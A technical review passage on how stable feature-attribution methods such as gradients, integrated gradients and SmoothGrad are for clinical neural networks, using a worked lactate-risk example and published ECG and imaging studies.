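The gradient depends only on the slope at the reading. A ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces that join without a jump but can have very different slopes. Here, two pieces meet at a lactate of 3, with a slope of 2 below it and 0 above it, so moving the reading from 2.95 to 3.05 drops the gradient from 2 to 0. Integrated gradients adds up the change in output from 1.5 to the reading, so the same move increases lactate's contribution by only 0.1 (0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 0).

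Integrated gradients can still jump when inputs interact. If a network outputs min(x₁, x₂), the lower of two test results, and the reference is (0, 0), the method attributes the whole output to the lower test. When x₁ is 2.99 and x₂ is 3, x₁ gets 2.99 and x₂ gets nothing. If x₁ is measured as 3.01 instead, x₂ gets 3 and x₁ gets nothing. The output changes by only 0.01, but the whole attribution moves from one test to the other. Shapley's rule gives each test about 1.5 in both cases.

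Researchers first described this kind of instability in general-purpose networks. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that small changes to an input can greatly change its interpretation, and compared these changes to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a network. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that most methods of the time gave unstable explanations for nearly identical inputs. A blood analyser's errors are not designed to mislead, so their typical effect may be milder than the worst case.

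Testing the prediction is not enough to detect the problem. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) scores an explanation's stability by adding noise and counting how often the predicted class stays the same. This is reasonable for that paper's explanations, which are themselves altered electrocardiograms. But the gradient for lactate would easily pass such a test, because both readings give a high risk.

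### Measuring stability

Most stability measures compare a patient's attribution with those for slightly altered copies of the patient's record. The table shows five of these measures for the change from 2.95 to 3.05.

| Measure | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change in attribution | 2 | 0.1 |
| Change per unit of lactate | 20 | 1 |
| Relative change per unit of log-odds | 10 | 0.34 |
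| Spearman rank correlation | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.37 | 1.00 |

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposes max-sensitivity, the largest change in attribution within a chosen distance r of the patient:

max-sensitivity = the maximum of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the attribution for input x. Max-sensitivity depends heavily on r, which sets how far the input can vary. For a lactate of 2.95, the gradient's max-sensitivity is 2 if lactate can vary by 0.1, but 0 if it can vary by only 0.04, because no perturbed copy then reaches 3, where the gradient changes. Max-sensitivity also doesn't show how often the largest change occurs.

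The measure in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* divides the change in attribution by the change in input. For gradient attribution, this ratio has no upper limit at a bend in a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps there however close the two inputs are. For readings of 2.999 and 3.001, the ratio would be 1,000 instead of 20.

A large change in attribution is easier to justify if the network's output also changed a lot. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the relative change in attribution by the relative change in the input, in the network's internal representation or in its output. The output-based ratio can become very large merely because the output hardly changed. It is also undefined when an attribution starts at zero, as in going from 3.05 back to 2.95, because calculating the relative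 change would require dividing by zero.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the features, so it would be 1 if every contribution shrank to a tenth of its size, but it can fall sharply when dozens of unimportant features swap places. Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers, also ignores overall size. Readers may also misread a published score if they don't know its scale. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* alters photographs in six ways, such as blurring or brightening them, and rescales the average rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so completely unrelated attributions score 0.5.

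In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) average the change in attribution over ordinary random disturbances instead of looking for the worst one. If the average change is Δ, their reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ). Suppose a blood analyser's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true lactate is 2.95. About 31% of repeat readings would then exceed 3, so the gradient would change by 0.62 on average, giving a score of 1/1.62, which is also about 0.62. If the hospital reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre, the readings are about nine times as large and the gradient is about a ninth as large. With plain distance as the measure of change, the score rises to 0.94, although neither the blood nor the network has changed.

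All these measures share a weakness, because an attribution that gave every patient the same numbers would be perfectly stable but useless, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* points out. Myana and colleagues came close to this extreme when they raised the one adjustable setting in their variant of integrated gradients. Higher settings spread each change in output more evenly over the pixels and made the attributions steadily less noisy, but the attributions matched the objects in the photographs best at an intermediate setting.

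Spreading attribution evenly also makes a method look better than it is on max-sensitivity, because small numbers can only change by small amounts. On the ResNet101 image network, the variant's max-sensitivity was about 8,000 times lower than that of integrated gradients. On a relative measure, which accounts for the size of the attribution, it was about 28 times lower, which is still a large improvement.

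### SmoothGrad

The commonest remedy for a jumping gradient is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced for image networks. It has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level, σ.
2. Make n copies of the patient's record and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
3. Run backpropagation on every copy.
4. Average the gradients, feature by feature.

As a formula,

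smoothed gradient = (1/n) Σ ∇F(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ

Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to only the lactate. A noisy copy has a lactate gradient of 2 if its lactate is between 1 and 3, and 0 otherwise. For a reading of 2.95, 54% of copies fall in that range, so the average gradient is 1.08. For a reading of 3.05, 46% do, so the average is 0.92. Averaging therefore reduces the drop in gradient between the two readings from 2 to 0.16.

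| Noise (standard deviation) | Lactate 2.95 | Lactate 3.05 | Lactate 1.5 (typical patient) | Lactate 5 (the patient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

More noise brings the attributions for the two similar readings closer together, but it also makes those for different patients look alike. It hardly helps with saturation, since the patient with a lactate of 5 still has a gradient of almost zero unless the noise is very large. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the smoothed gradient can change no faster than the network's largest gradient divided by 2σ, so halving the noise doubles this limit. In the invented network with σ = 0.5, the limit is 2 per millimole of lactate, and the actual rate near a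 lactate of 3 is 1.6.

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range gave the clearest pictures, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. They judged this by eye, so their settings do not transfer easily to a patient's record. If recorded lactate values ran from 0.5 to 20.5, noise of 10% would have a standard deviation of 2, and nearly a quarter of the typical patient's copies would have a negative lactate. A yes/no input such as the vasopressor would take impossible values like 0.9. Matching the noise to the measurement's own error seems better, because the average then covers lactate values the patient might really have.

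Fifty copies are also too few to estimate the numbers above reliably. With σ = 0.5, the random error in an average over 50 copies is about 0.14, nearly as large as the difference between 1.08 and 0.92. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 10,000 copies. Running SmoothGrad twice on the same patient can therefore give different charts unless the software reuses the same random numbers.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) study this run-to-run variation for methods that rely on random sampling. They run a method 50 times on one case and count how many of the top-ranked features have scores that stay clearly apart. On a heart-disease dataset with a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% of cases, and on a diabetes dataset it did so in all cases. The same procedure would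 show how far to trust a SmoothGrad ranking.

### What smoothing gives up

The smoothed gradient is the exact gradient of a different network, whose output at each point is the original network's output averaged over the noisy copies. Averaging rounds off the corner in the output at a lactate of 3. For a patient with that lactate and the same heart rate and vasopressor, the original network gives log-odds of 2.2, a risk of 90%. With σ = 0.5, the averaged network gives log-odds of 1.8, a risk of 86%. The screen would show the original network's 90% risk beside a chart of attributions for the averaged network.

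Whether the plain or the smoothed gradient is more accurate depends on the size of change a clinician is considering. From a lactate of 2.95, lowering the reading by 0.5 lowers the log-odds by 1, while raising it by 0.5 adds only 0.1. The plain gradient of 2 predicts a change of 1 in both directions, which is correct for the decrease but 0.9 too large for the increase. The smoothed gradient of 1.08 predicts a change of 0.54 in both directions, and its average squared error is half as large. For lactate changes of 0.04, the plain gradient is exactly right and the smoothed one predicts only about half the real change.

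*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a possible trade-off between an explanation's stability and its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the network's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey define the trade-off more precisely, as one between faithfulness at the patient's exact values and average faithfulness over the surrounding region. Smoothing can improve the average while making the explanation less faithful at the exact values.

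The evidence on SmoothGrad is mixed. In tests by Myana and colleagues, it had a lower max-sensitivity than integrated gradients on all six image networks, for example 0.14 against 0.69 on ResNet101. But on the same network, SmoothGrad scored higher on a measure of relative change in attribution per relative change in input, at 102 against 30. SmoothGrad also came last on all six networks in a test that reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the network's confidence rises.

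SmoothGrad did much better on electrocardiogram networks in *Signal or noise?*, which altered the parts of each recording that an attribution ranked highest. Altering 30% of the input according to SmoothGrad's rankings reduced the networks' ability to separate patients to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the plain gradient's rankings. SmoothGrad's results on photographs are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on clinical signals.

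Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2025), in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, applied the method to networks that classify autism from the brain scans of 870 people with around 70% accuracy. They standardised the scan features first, so noise of a fixed size has the same meaning for each feature.

### Missing readings and misplaced heartbeats

Clinical noise includes missing readings as well as small random errors in laboratory values. *INTERVenE* (2026) examined software that turns raw readings into states and trends, which are then fed to a network. In 500 hospital admissions, shifting the values by up to 5% of the gap between neighbouring cut-offs left 97.2% of the states and 97.9% of the trends in agreement with the originals. Deleting one reading in ten lowered the agreement to 93.9% for states and 85.6% for trends. The test did not include attributions,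 but a network that receives different trends will generally produce different attributions.

Filling in missing measurements creates errors that do not average out. Suppose the laboratory loses the hypothetical patient's sample, which had a lactate of 5. If the software carries forward an earlier reading of 2, the predicted risk falls from 90% to 55% and lactate's contribution falls from +3.0 to +1.0. If it fills in the typical value of 1.5, which is also the reference value, lactate's contribution is zero, however abnormal the real value was.

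*Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) measured this kind of bias in data from several sites, some of which lacked whole groups of features. Filling in the missing features before computing Shapley values gave a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods that left them missing. All the standard filling methods in the study produced systematic error.

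Shifting an electrocardiogram in time can change the attribution without changing the prediction. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* used recordings from 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and a network that recognised the activity with 98.5% accuracy. It used a resting recording as the reference for integrated gradients. If the two recordings start at different points in the heartbeat, a tall spike in one may line up with a flat stretch in the other, which can create a large contribution unrelated to the activity.

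The researchers align the resting recording with the other recording by shifting it by up to one heartbeat. For each shift, they multiply the two recordings point by point and add up the products, then keep the shift whose total has the largest absolute value. Because this rule ignores the sign, it could in principle choose a shift where one recording closely matches the other turned upside down.

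After alignment, the tall spikes (QRS complexes) consistently got low scores, while the smaller P and T waves got high ones. The paper's explanation is that exercise changes the spikes least. The alignment may also lower their scores, because tall spikes dominate the total used to match the recordings. Once the spikes coincide, the recordings differ little there, so the scores are low even if the network is sensitive to the spikes. The paper illustrates the correction with examples but does not measure how much it stabilises the attributions.

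Chest muscles strongly disturbed the lead between the two arms, and the network seemed to rely on that lead most, probably because the disturbance helps to identify the activity. An attribution that highlights an electrode artefact may therefore describe the network accurately. Smoothing that highlight away would hide a fault that a hospital should know about before using a similar network to detect disease.

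### Tests on clinical networks

Few clinical studies evaluate the robustness of their explanations. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviewed 75 studies and found that 62 had no such evaluation.

In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained two identical networks to recognise a dangerously long QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover electrically. They gave one network an ordinary black trace of a single heartbeat, and the other the same trace with the area under the QT interval filled in colours that reflect a clinical risk chart. The training data came from 22 healthy volunteers, and the test data from people with epilepsy in UK Biobank, a large British research database.

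The researchers slightly altered the images and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting attributions. They also measured faithfulness by how much the predicted risk fell when they disturbed the regions an explanation ranked highest. The table gives the median results for 125 at-risk heartbeats from the first visit.

| Method | Stability, black trace | Stability, coloured trace | Faithfulness, coloured trace |
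|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (size only) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT, averaged over noisy copies | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, produced stable but uninformative attributions. Its maps hardly changed, but disturbing the regions they highlighted had almost no effect on the prediction. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, did well on both measures. Integrated gradients was only slightly more stable than the plain gradient, a much smaller advantage than in the lactate example.

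Colouring the trace improved the stability of almost every method. It also raised the network's AUC from 0.72 to 0.90, so the comparison is partly between a good network and a poor one. Among the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly, the gain in stability remained for six of seven methods, but the gain in faithfulness did not. The 125 heartbeats came from only 17 people. Data from a second visit gave nearly the same results, but came mostly from the same people. The paper does not state how large the alterations were.

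In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) added a small, fixed amount of random noise to the inputs in four public datasets of tabular healthcare data. Explanations changed little for TabNet, a neural network that selects features for each patient, and for EBM, an additive model. The researchers applied SHAP and LIME only to a random forest, where LIME's explanations varied more from patient to patient than SHAP's. None of these explanations came from gradients, and a random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in steps. The study therefore gives little indication of how stable integrated gradients would be for a hospital risk network.

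### Training a smoother network

Another approach is to change the network so that its gradient varies less. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a one-layer network F(x) = H(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and H is a smooth function. For two nearby inputs x and x′, they show that

‖∇F(x′) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ (largest |H″|) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

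H″ is the rate at which the slope of H changes. The gradient therefore stays stable when H curves gently and the weights are small, and doubling the weights quadruples the limit. A ReLU has no finite H″ at its bend, so the formula does not limit jumps like the one at a lactate of 3.

The researchers then tested adversarial training on three collections of ordinary images. This method searches for a small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. They also tested a version that blurs the network's internal feature maps with a simple filter. When the images contained random noise, adversarial training made the attributions more stable than normal training, and adding the filter made them more stable still.

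Relative to changes in the output, however, adversarial training made the attributions less stable. For the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the instability score rose from 11.0 to 13.1, and the filter brought it back only to 11.8. On all three datasets, for both the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the filter lowered the score, but normal training still had the lowest. This may be partly because the score divides the change in attributions by the change in output. Adversarial training aims to keep the output steady, so it can raise the score even if the attributions change no more than before.

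In a survey of 65 graduate students, trust in the network's classification averaged 2.0 out of 5 with maps from normal training and 3.1 with either adversarial training or the filter added. Both methods also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 90% to 80% on Fashion-MNIST. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from 96% to 71% with adversarial training and to 67% with the filter.

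## Whether retrained networks and different methods agree

If a hospital retrains its risk network on the same patients and changes only the random starting weights, the new network can be just as accurate but give a patient a different attribution chart. For example, creatinine and urea are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose their standardised values are nearly equal in every patient, and a network adds w₁ × creatinine + w₂ × urea to the log-odds. Any two weights that sum to 1 then give nearly the same predictions.

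The table shows three such networks for a patient with both values at 1, compared with a reference of 0.

| Starting weights | Trained weights | Creatinine's contribution | Urea's contribution | Output | Output if urea were 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.6) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (−0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2.6, −2.4) | (3, −2) | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The contribution methods integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give the numbers in the table, because the output is a sum of one term per feature.

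Training does not determine how the weight is split between the two values either. If the values are exactly equal, a small change in either weight has the same effect on the error, so every training step adds the same amount to both weights and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. The start in the last row is unusually large, and ordinary starts give milder splits. If the values are only nearly equal, training moves the weights towards one answer because of the few patients in whom the values differ, but it may stop long before the weights get there. Many developers add a penalty on large weights, which would favour (0.5, 0.5). The networks would then agree, but only because of the penalty, so we would learn nothing about kidneys from the even split.

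The three networks give different outputs in the last column (1, 2 and −1), where urea is well above creatinine, as can happen in a dehydrated patient. They agree only on patients like those in the training data.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove a more extreme result for networks that output a yes/no label. For any such network and almost any unrelated function g, there is another function that gives the same labels as the network but has the gradients of g, except in a band around the decision boundary that can be as narrow as one likes. It is built by adding a constant to g wherever the network outputs yes, to make the value positive, and subtracting one wherever the network outputs no, to make it negative. This works because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a gradient. A risk network has less freedom because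 its percentages have to be right too.

### Four experiments on electrocardiogram networks

The largest clinical test of such differences is *Signal or noise?*, published in March 2026. The researchers used 873,710 electrocardiograms (ECGs) from 192,257 patients in Utrecht and reduced each ECG to one representative heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The researchers then applied 12 attribution methods to the 90 networks, which produced more than 1.5 million attribution maps.

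| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between methods | The attribution method | Correlations from below 0.10 to 0.96 |
| Self-consistency | The random starting weights | Correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods |
| Randomised weights | The learned weights, layer by layer | Correlation with the original map fell to near zero for 9 of 12 methods |
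| Perturbation | The 30% of the ECG that a method ranked highest | AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.92 |

In the first experiment, the methods fell roughly into families. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad. Among methods that compare the ECG with a reference, correlations ranged from 0.34 for DeepLiftSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several references, to 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients. Gradient × input also belonged to this family, although it needs only a gradient. Grad-CAM and related methods hardly agreed even with each other, and correlations between families were all low.

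Self-consistency is the correlation between attributions from networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights. It was highest for SmoothGrad (0.82) and lowest for Guided Grad-CAM (0.29), which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation. The square of the correlation is the share of variation that two maps have in common, which was 67% for SmoothGrad, 8% for Guided Grad-CAM and between 17% and 42% for most of the others. Self-consistency varied much less by diagnosis than by method, ranging from 0.54 to 0.62 across the nine diagnoses when averaged over all methods.

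The researchers randomised the weights of only one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. They started at the output layer and worked back towards the input, recomputing the maps at each step. Most maps lost their resemblance to the originals within three steps, as fast as the network lost its accuracy. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation maps kept some correlation with the originals even after every layer was random.

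For the perturbation test, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked 1% of points with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise, and repeated this 30 times. The AUROC fell most when SmoothGrad ranked the points, and it fell about as much with gradient × input and DeepLiftSHAP as with the plain gradient. With most other methods it ended near 0.75, while with Grad-CAM it barely fell and was still 0.92.

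*Signal or noise?* concludes that these methods are too unreliable for critical uses in healthcare. That may be right, but low agreement is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

### When methods disagree

The plain gradient and integrated gradients measure different things, so both can be right about the same network and still disagree. For the invented patient with a lactate of 5, the gradients for lactate, heart rate and vasopressor are 0, 0.02 and 0.8, while the integrated gradients, measured from the typical patient, are 3.0, −0.2 and 0.8. The correlation between these lists is −0.23, although every number in them is correct. The low correlations between families of methods in the ECG study are therefore no evidence that any method failed. The researchers accept this and treat the correlations as a measure of the methods' similarity, not their accuracy.

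Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the disagreement between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top features, their order, or their signs differed.

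Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On the tabular data about defendants and applicants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. The ECG study found the same two groups, which suggests that the split comes from the mathematics of the methods rather than from something specific to ECG data. In an online study of how people resolve such disagreements, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do in 86% of responses.

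Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is true of the gradient and integrated gradients, where the user only has to decide which quantity they want. It is less convincing for two methods meant to measure the same quantity. If both are supposed to give contributions relative to the same reference and their signs differ, the user needs to find out whether the cause is an interaction between features, too few samples or a software fault.

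### When retrained networks disagree

The axiom of implementation invariance applies only to networks that give the same output for every input. The ECG study uses it to argue that its networks' maps should have been similar because the networks were all accurate, but the outputs of equally accurate networks can differ. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom and still gives (1, 0) for one kidney network and (3, −2) for another.

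The plain gradient and integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so the same network and patient always give the same result. The axiom therefore implies that if two retrained networks give different contributions for one patient and one reference, the networks must differ somewhere on or near the path between that patient and the reference. Low self-consistency then reflects a real difference between the networks.

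Networks that differ only slightly can produce very different attributions. Suppose the invented risk network is retrained twice, and the response to lactate levels off at 2.9 in one version and 3.1 in the other, instead of at 3. For a patient with a lactate of 3, the two log-odds differ by only 0.2.

| Method (lactate of 3) | Levels off at 2.9 | Levels off at 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 2 |
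| SmoothGrad (noise of 0.5) | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients, from the typical patient | 2.8 | 3.0 |

All six numbers are correct for their own network and method. The plain gradient magnifies the difference between the networks. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input shrinks that difference, which may partly explain SmoothGrad's high self-consistency on ECGs.

Methods that draw random samples can also give different results when rerun on the same network. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated this source of disagreement from retraining. They first retrained the network with the explanation's settings fixed, then kept one network and redrew the 100 reference cases that SHAP uses for comparison. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, including one of 392 people tested for diabetes, and redrawing caused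 more on large ones. The top-ranked features could change even when the network was very confident. GradientSHAP also draws references at random, so a developer should rerun it on a single network before attributing differences to retraining.

The effect of retraining on attributions varies widely. Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each tabular dataset and 200 on each image dataset, then compared plain gradients between pairs of networks. The table shows, for their three medical datasets, the share of the five highest-ranked features that two attributions had in common. For comparison, it also shows the overlap between different patients in the same network.

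| Data | Different patients, same network | Same patient, new random start | Same patient, one training case removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin dose | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Images of bowel tissue | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The seizure networks were about 98% accurate, but two of them shared no more top features for the same patient than one network did for two different patients. The features in that dataset are successive points in a recording of brain activity, and neighbouring points carry much the same information, as creatinine and urea do. The warfarin networks agreed far better, although they were only about 69% accurate.

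Other studies also found partial agreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP rankings from equally accurate models on 24 tabular datasets and found an average correlation of 0.55 between neural networks. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that integrated gradients ranked genes fairly consistently. A gene's position typically varied by about 10 percentile points between random starts, compared with 28 if the rankings had been unrelated.

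Whether low self-consistency is a problem depends on what the attribution is for. A nurse who wants to know why a network gave a particular score needs an attribution that is accurate for that network, and it doesn't matter if a retrained network would rely on different features. But low self-consistency is a serious problem for a researcher who uses attributions to discover which part of a heartbeat marks a disease, because training from a different random start could have led to a different discovery. *Signal or noise?* provides strong evidence for this concern about discovery.

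### Checks with random weights

An attribution method can also be consistent because it hardly depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the weight-randomisation test to detect this, along with a second test that trains a network to memorise shuffled training labels. A map that looks the same after either change can't explain what the network learned. In image networks, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The maps from the two failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

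After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still looked like the original bird, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored signs. With signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its difference from a reference, so the outline of the picture appears in the map whatever the weights are. Similarly, in a patient's record, if neither the patient nor the reference is on a vasopressor, the drug's contribution is zero in both a trained network and a random one. Some leftover correlation is therefore harmless, and analysts should check signs as well as sizes.

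*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. The ECG results fit this only partly. Guided backpropagation kept some correlation, as expected, but so did the plain gradient, which had passed in 2018. Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed in 2018, dropped to near zero. The plain gradient may have kept some correlation because Captum, the software package used to make the ECG maps, returns its absolute value by default. Absolute values can stay large in the same parts of a heartbeat even when the signs have become random. The experiment used only one network, so the difference could also be peculiar to that network.

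SmoothGrad had the best self-consistency and did the most damage in the perturbation test, yet part of its map remained after everything the network had learned was removed. All three results are possible if the map combines what the network learned with a fixed pattern that comes from the heartbeat and the network's architecture. All ten retrained networks would share the fixed pattern, which would raise self-consistency. The pattern could also help in the perturbation test if it tended to pick out steep parts of the trace that any ECG network needs. A fairer score would compare the 0.82 correlation between trained networks' maps with the correlation between a trained network's map and a random network's map.

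The perturbation test has the same weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues saw in scrambling pixels. An AUROC of 0.50 shows that the network does no better than chance on the altered traces, but not that it relied on those points more than on any others in the original traces.

### Stability as a property of network and method together

Self-consistency in the ECG study ranged from 0.29 to 0.82 on the same 90 networks, so no single number describes how stable those networks' explanations are. Elangovan and Ting make this point in a July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They compare claiming stability without naming the attribution method to claiming statistical significance without naming the test.

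The study used three image networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. It compared each network's maps at two stages of training, first when only the network's last part had learned from X-rays and then after further training of its earlier layers. The comparison included only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table shows how much the highlighted areas overlapped between the stages for two methods related to Grad-CAM.

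| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 appears the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but only the top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 comes last either way. The experiment also differs from a test of self-consistency because the networks improved between the stages, from an AUROC of about 0.97 to above 0.99, so their maps would be expected to change. Like the ECG results, these results support the general claim, but they are weak evidence for the paper's advice to prefer DenseNet201 where explanations matter.

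Elangovan and Ting accept the objection that different methods measure different things, and rightly reply that a result from one method therefore can't support a general claim about stability. They recommend that researchers report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, that regulators require manufacturers to name the method, and that benchmarks penalise networks whose stability depends on the method. Naming the method is easy and removes a real ambiguity. The penalty is harder to defend, because a network can have steady contributions and unstable gradients simply because its response to lactate flattens out. Elangovan and Ting also describe Krishna and colleagues' 84% as coming from a large study of practitioners, but the figure represents 21 of 25 people, all outside medicine.

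*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the network so that explanation methods agree, with a setting that controls how much weight training gives to agreement. This could make charts less confusing, but it changes the network to suit the explanations. If the patients' data support a flat response above a lactate of 3, training that discourages this response to increase agreement could make the predictions worse.

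### Averaging over an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained with different random starts or on different samples of patients. Black and colleagues averaged the gradients of up to 20 networks and compared one ensemble with another. Averaging roughly doubled the agreement on their main measures, and larger ensembles agreed more. They also let an ensemble abstain when the vote between two labels was too close. Ensembles of five networks always abstained, because five networks choosing labels at random would all agree 6% of the time, above the 5% limit the researchers had set. Ensembles of ten abstained on 1% to 5% of cases in most datasets, and no two gave conflicting labels.

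Averaging the contributions from several networks gives the exact contributions to the average of their log-odds. A hospital that displays this average can explain it with the averaged chart. If the hospital displays a single network's score instead, the averaged chart, like a SmoothGrad chart, explains a different function from the one that produced the score.

The average can also be unlike any of the individual networks. Averaging the three kidney networks gives 1.33 for creatinine and −0.33 for urea, so urea seems to lower the risk, although it does so in only one of the three. With hundreds of ordinary random starts, the average would settle near 0.5 for each input, which is stable but hides how differently the networks work.

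In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) reconstructed a published search for marker genes in cancer, refitted the model on 20 resamples of the patients, and averaged the explanations into a list of 50 top genes. The refit that best matched this list had only 23 of those genes in its own top 50, and no gene on the list made the top 50 in all 20 refits.

In another experiment, Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to separate tumours from normal tissue, using weak to strong penalties on large weights. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the two ends of the range. The gene HMGCS2 ranked in the top 50 in 73 of 100 splits of the data when the penalty was strong, but in none when it was weak. It also appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that averaged over a conventional range of penalties, so the averaged list depended on which penalties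 the analyst chose to try. Random starts did not cause these differences, because logistic regression with such a penalty has a single best solution.

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, object to ensembles because each member uses the predictors differently. They instead train one network and penalise it when its predictions differ from those of 200 others, each trained on a resample of the patients. Among 40,830 people with heart attacks, this reduced the average distance between the network's predictions and the middle of the other 200 from 0.059 to 0.019.

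SHAP rankings from the new network correlated at 0.89 with those from an ordinarily trained one, which shows that the penalty left the explanation largely intact. It does not show that two retrained networks would agree. The penalty acts only on predictions, and the three kidney networks already make the same predictions for ordinary patients, so it would not help select one of them.

### Grouping features and putting intervals on them

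Adding the contributions of correlated features works better for the kidney networks. Creatinine and urea together contribute 1 in all three, so a chart with one bar for "kidney function" would stay the same after retraining. The bar is stable only when the two features stay correlated. For the dehydrated patient, with a creatinine of 1 and a urea of 2, it would be 1, 2 or −1 depending on the network, because the networks make different predictions for that patient. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a wide group can hide a large positive and a large negative contribution that nearly cancel.

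Some evidence suggests that grouping attributions by image region makes them more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds up attributions within regions of an image and correlates the region scores of different models. These correlations remained highly stable across random starts in two kinds of network, even though attribution maps can vary. But each correlation summarises many regions, so averaging may explain part of the stability.

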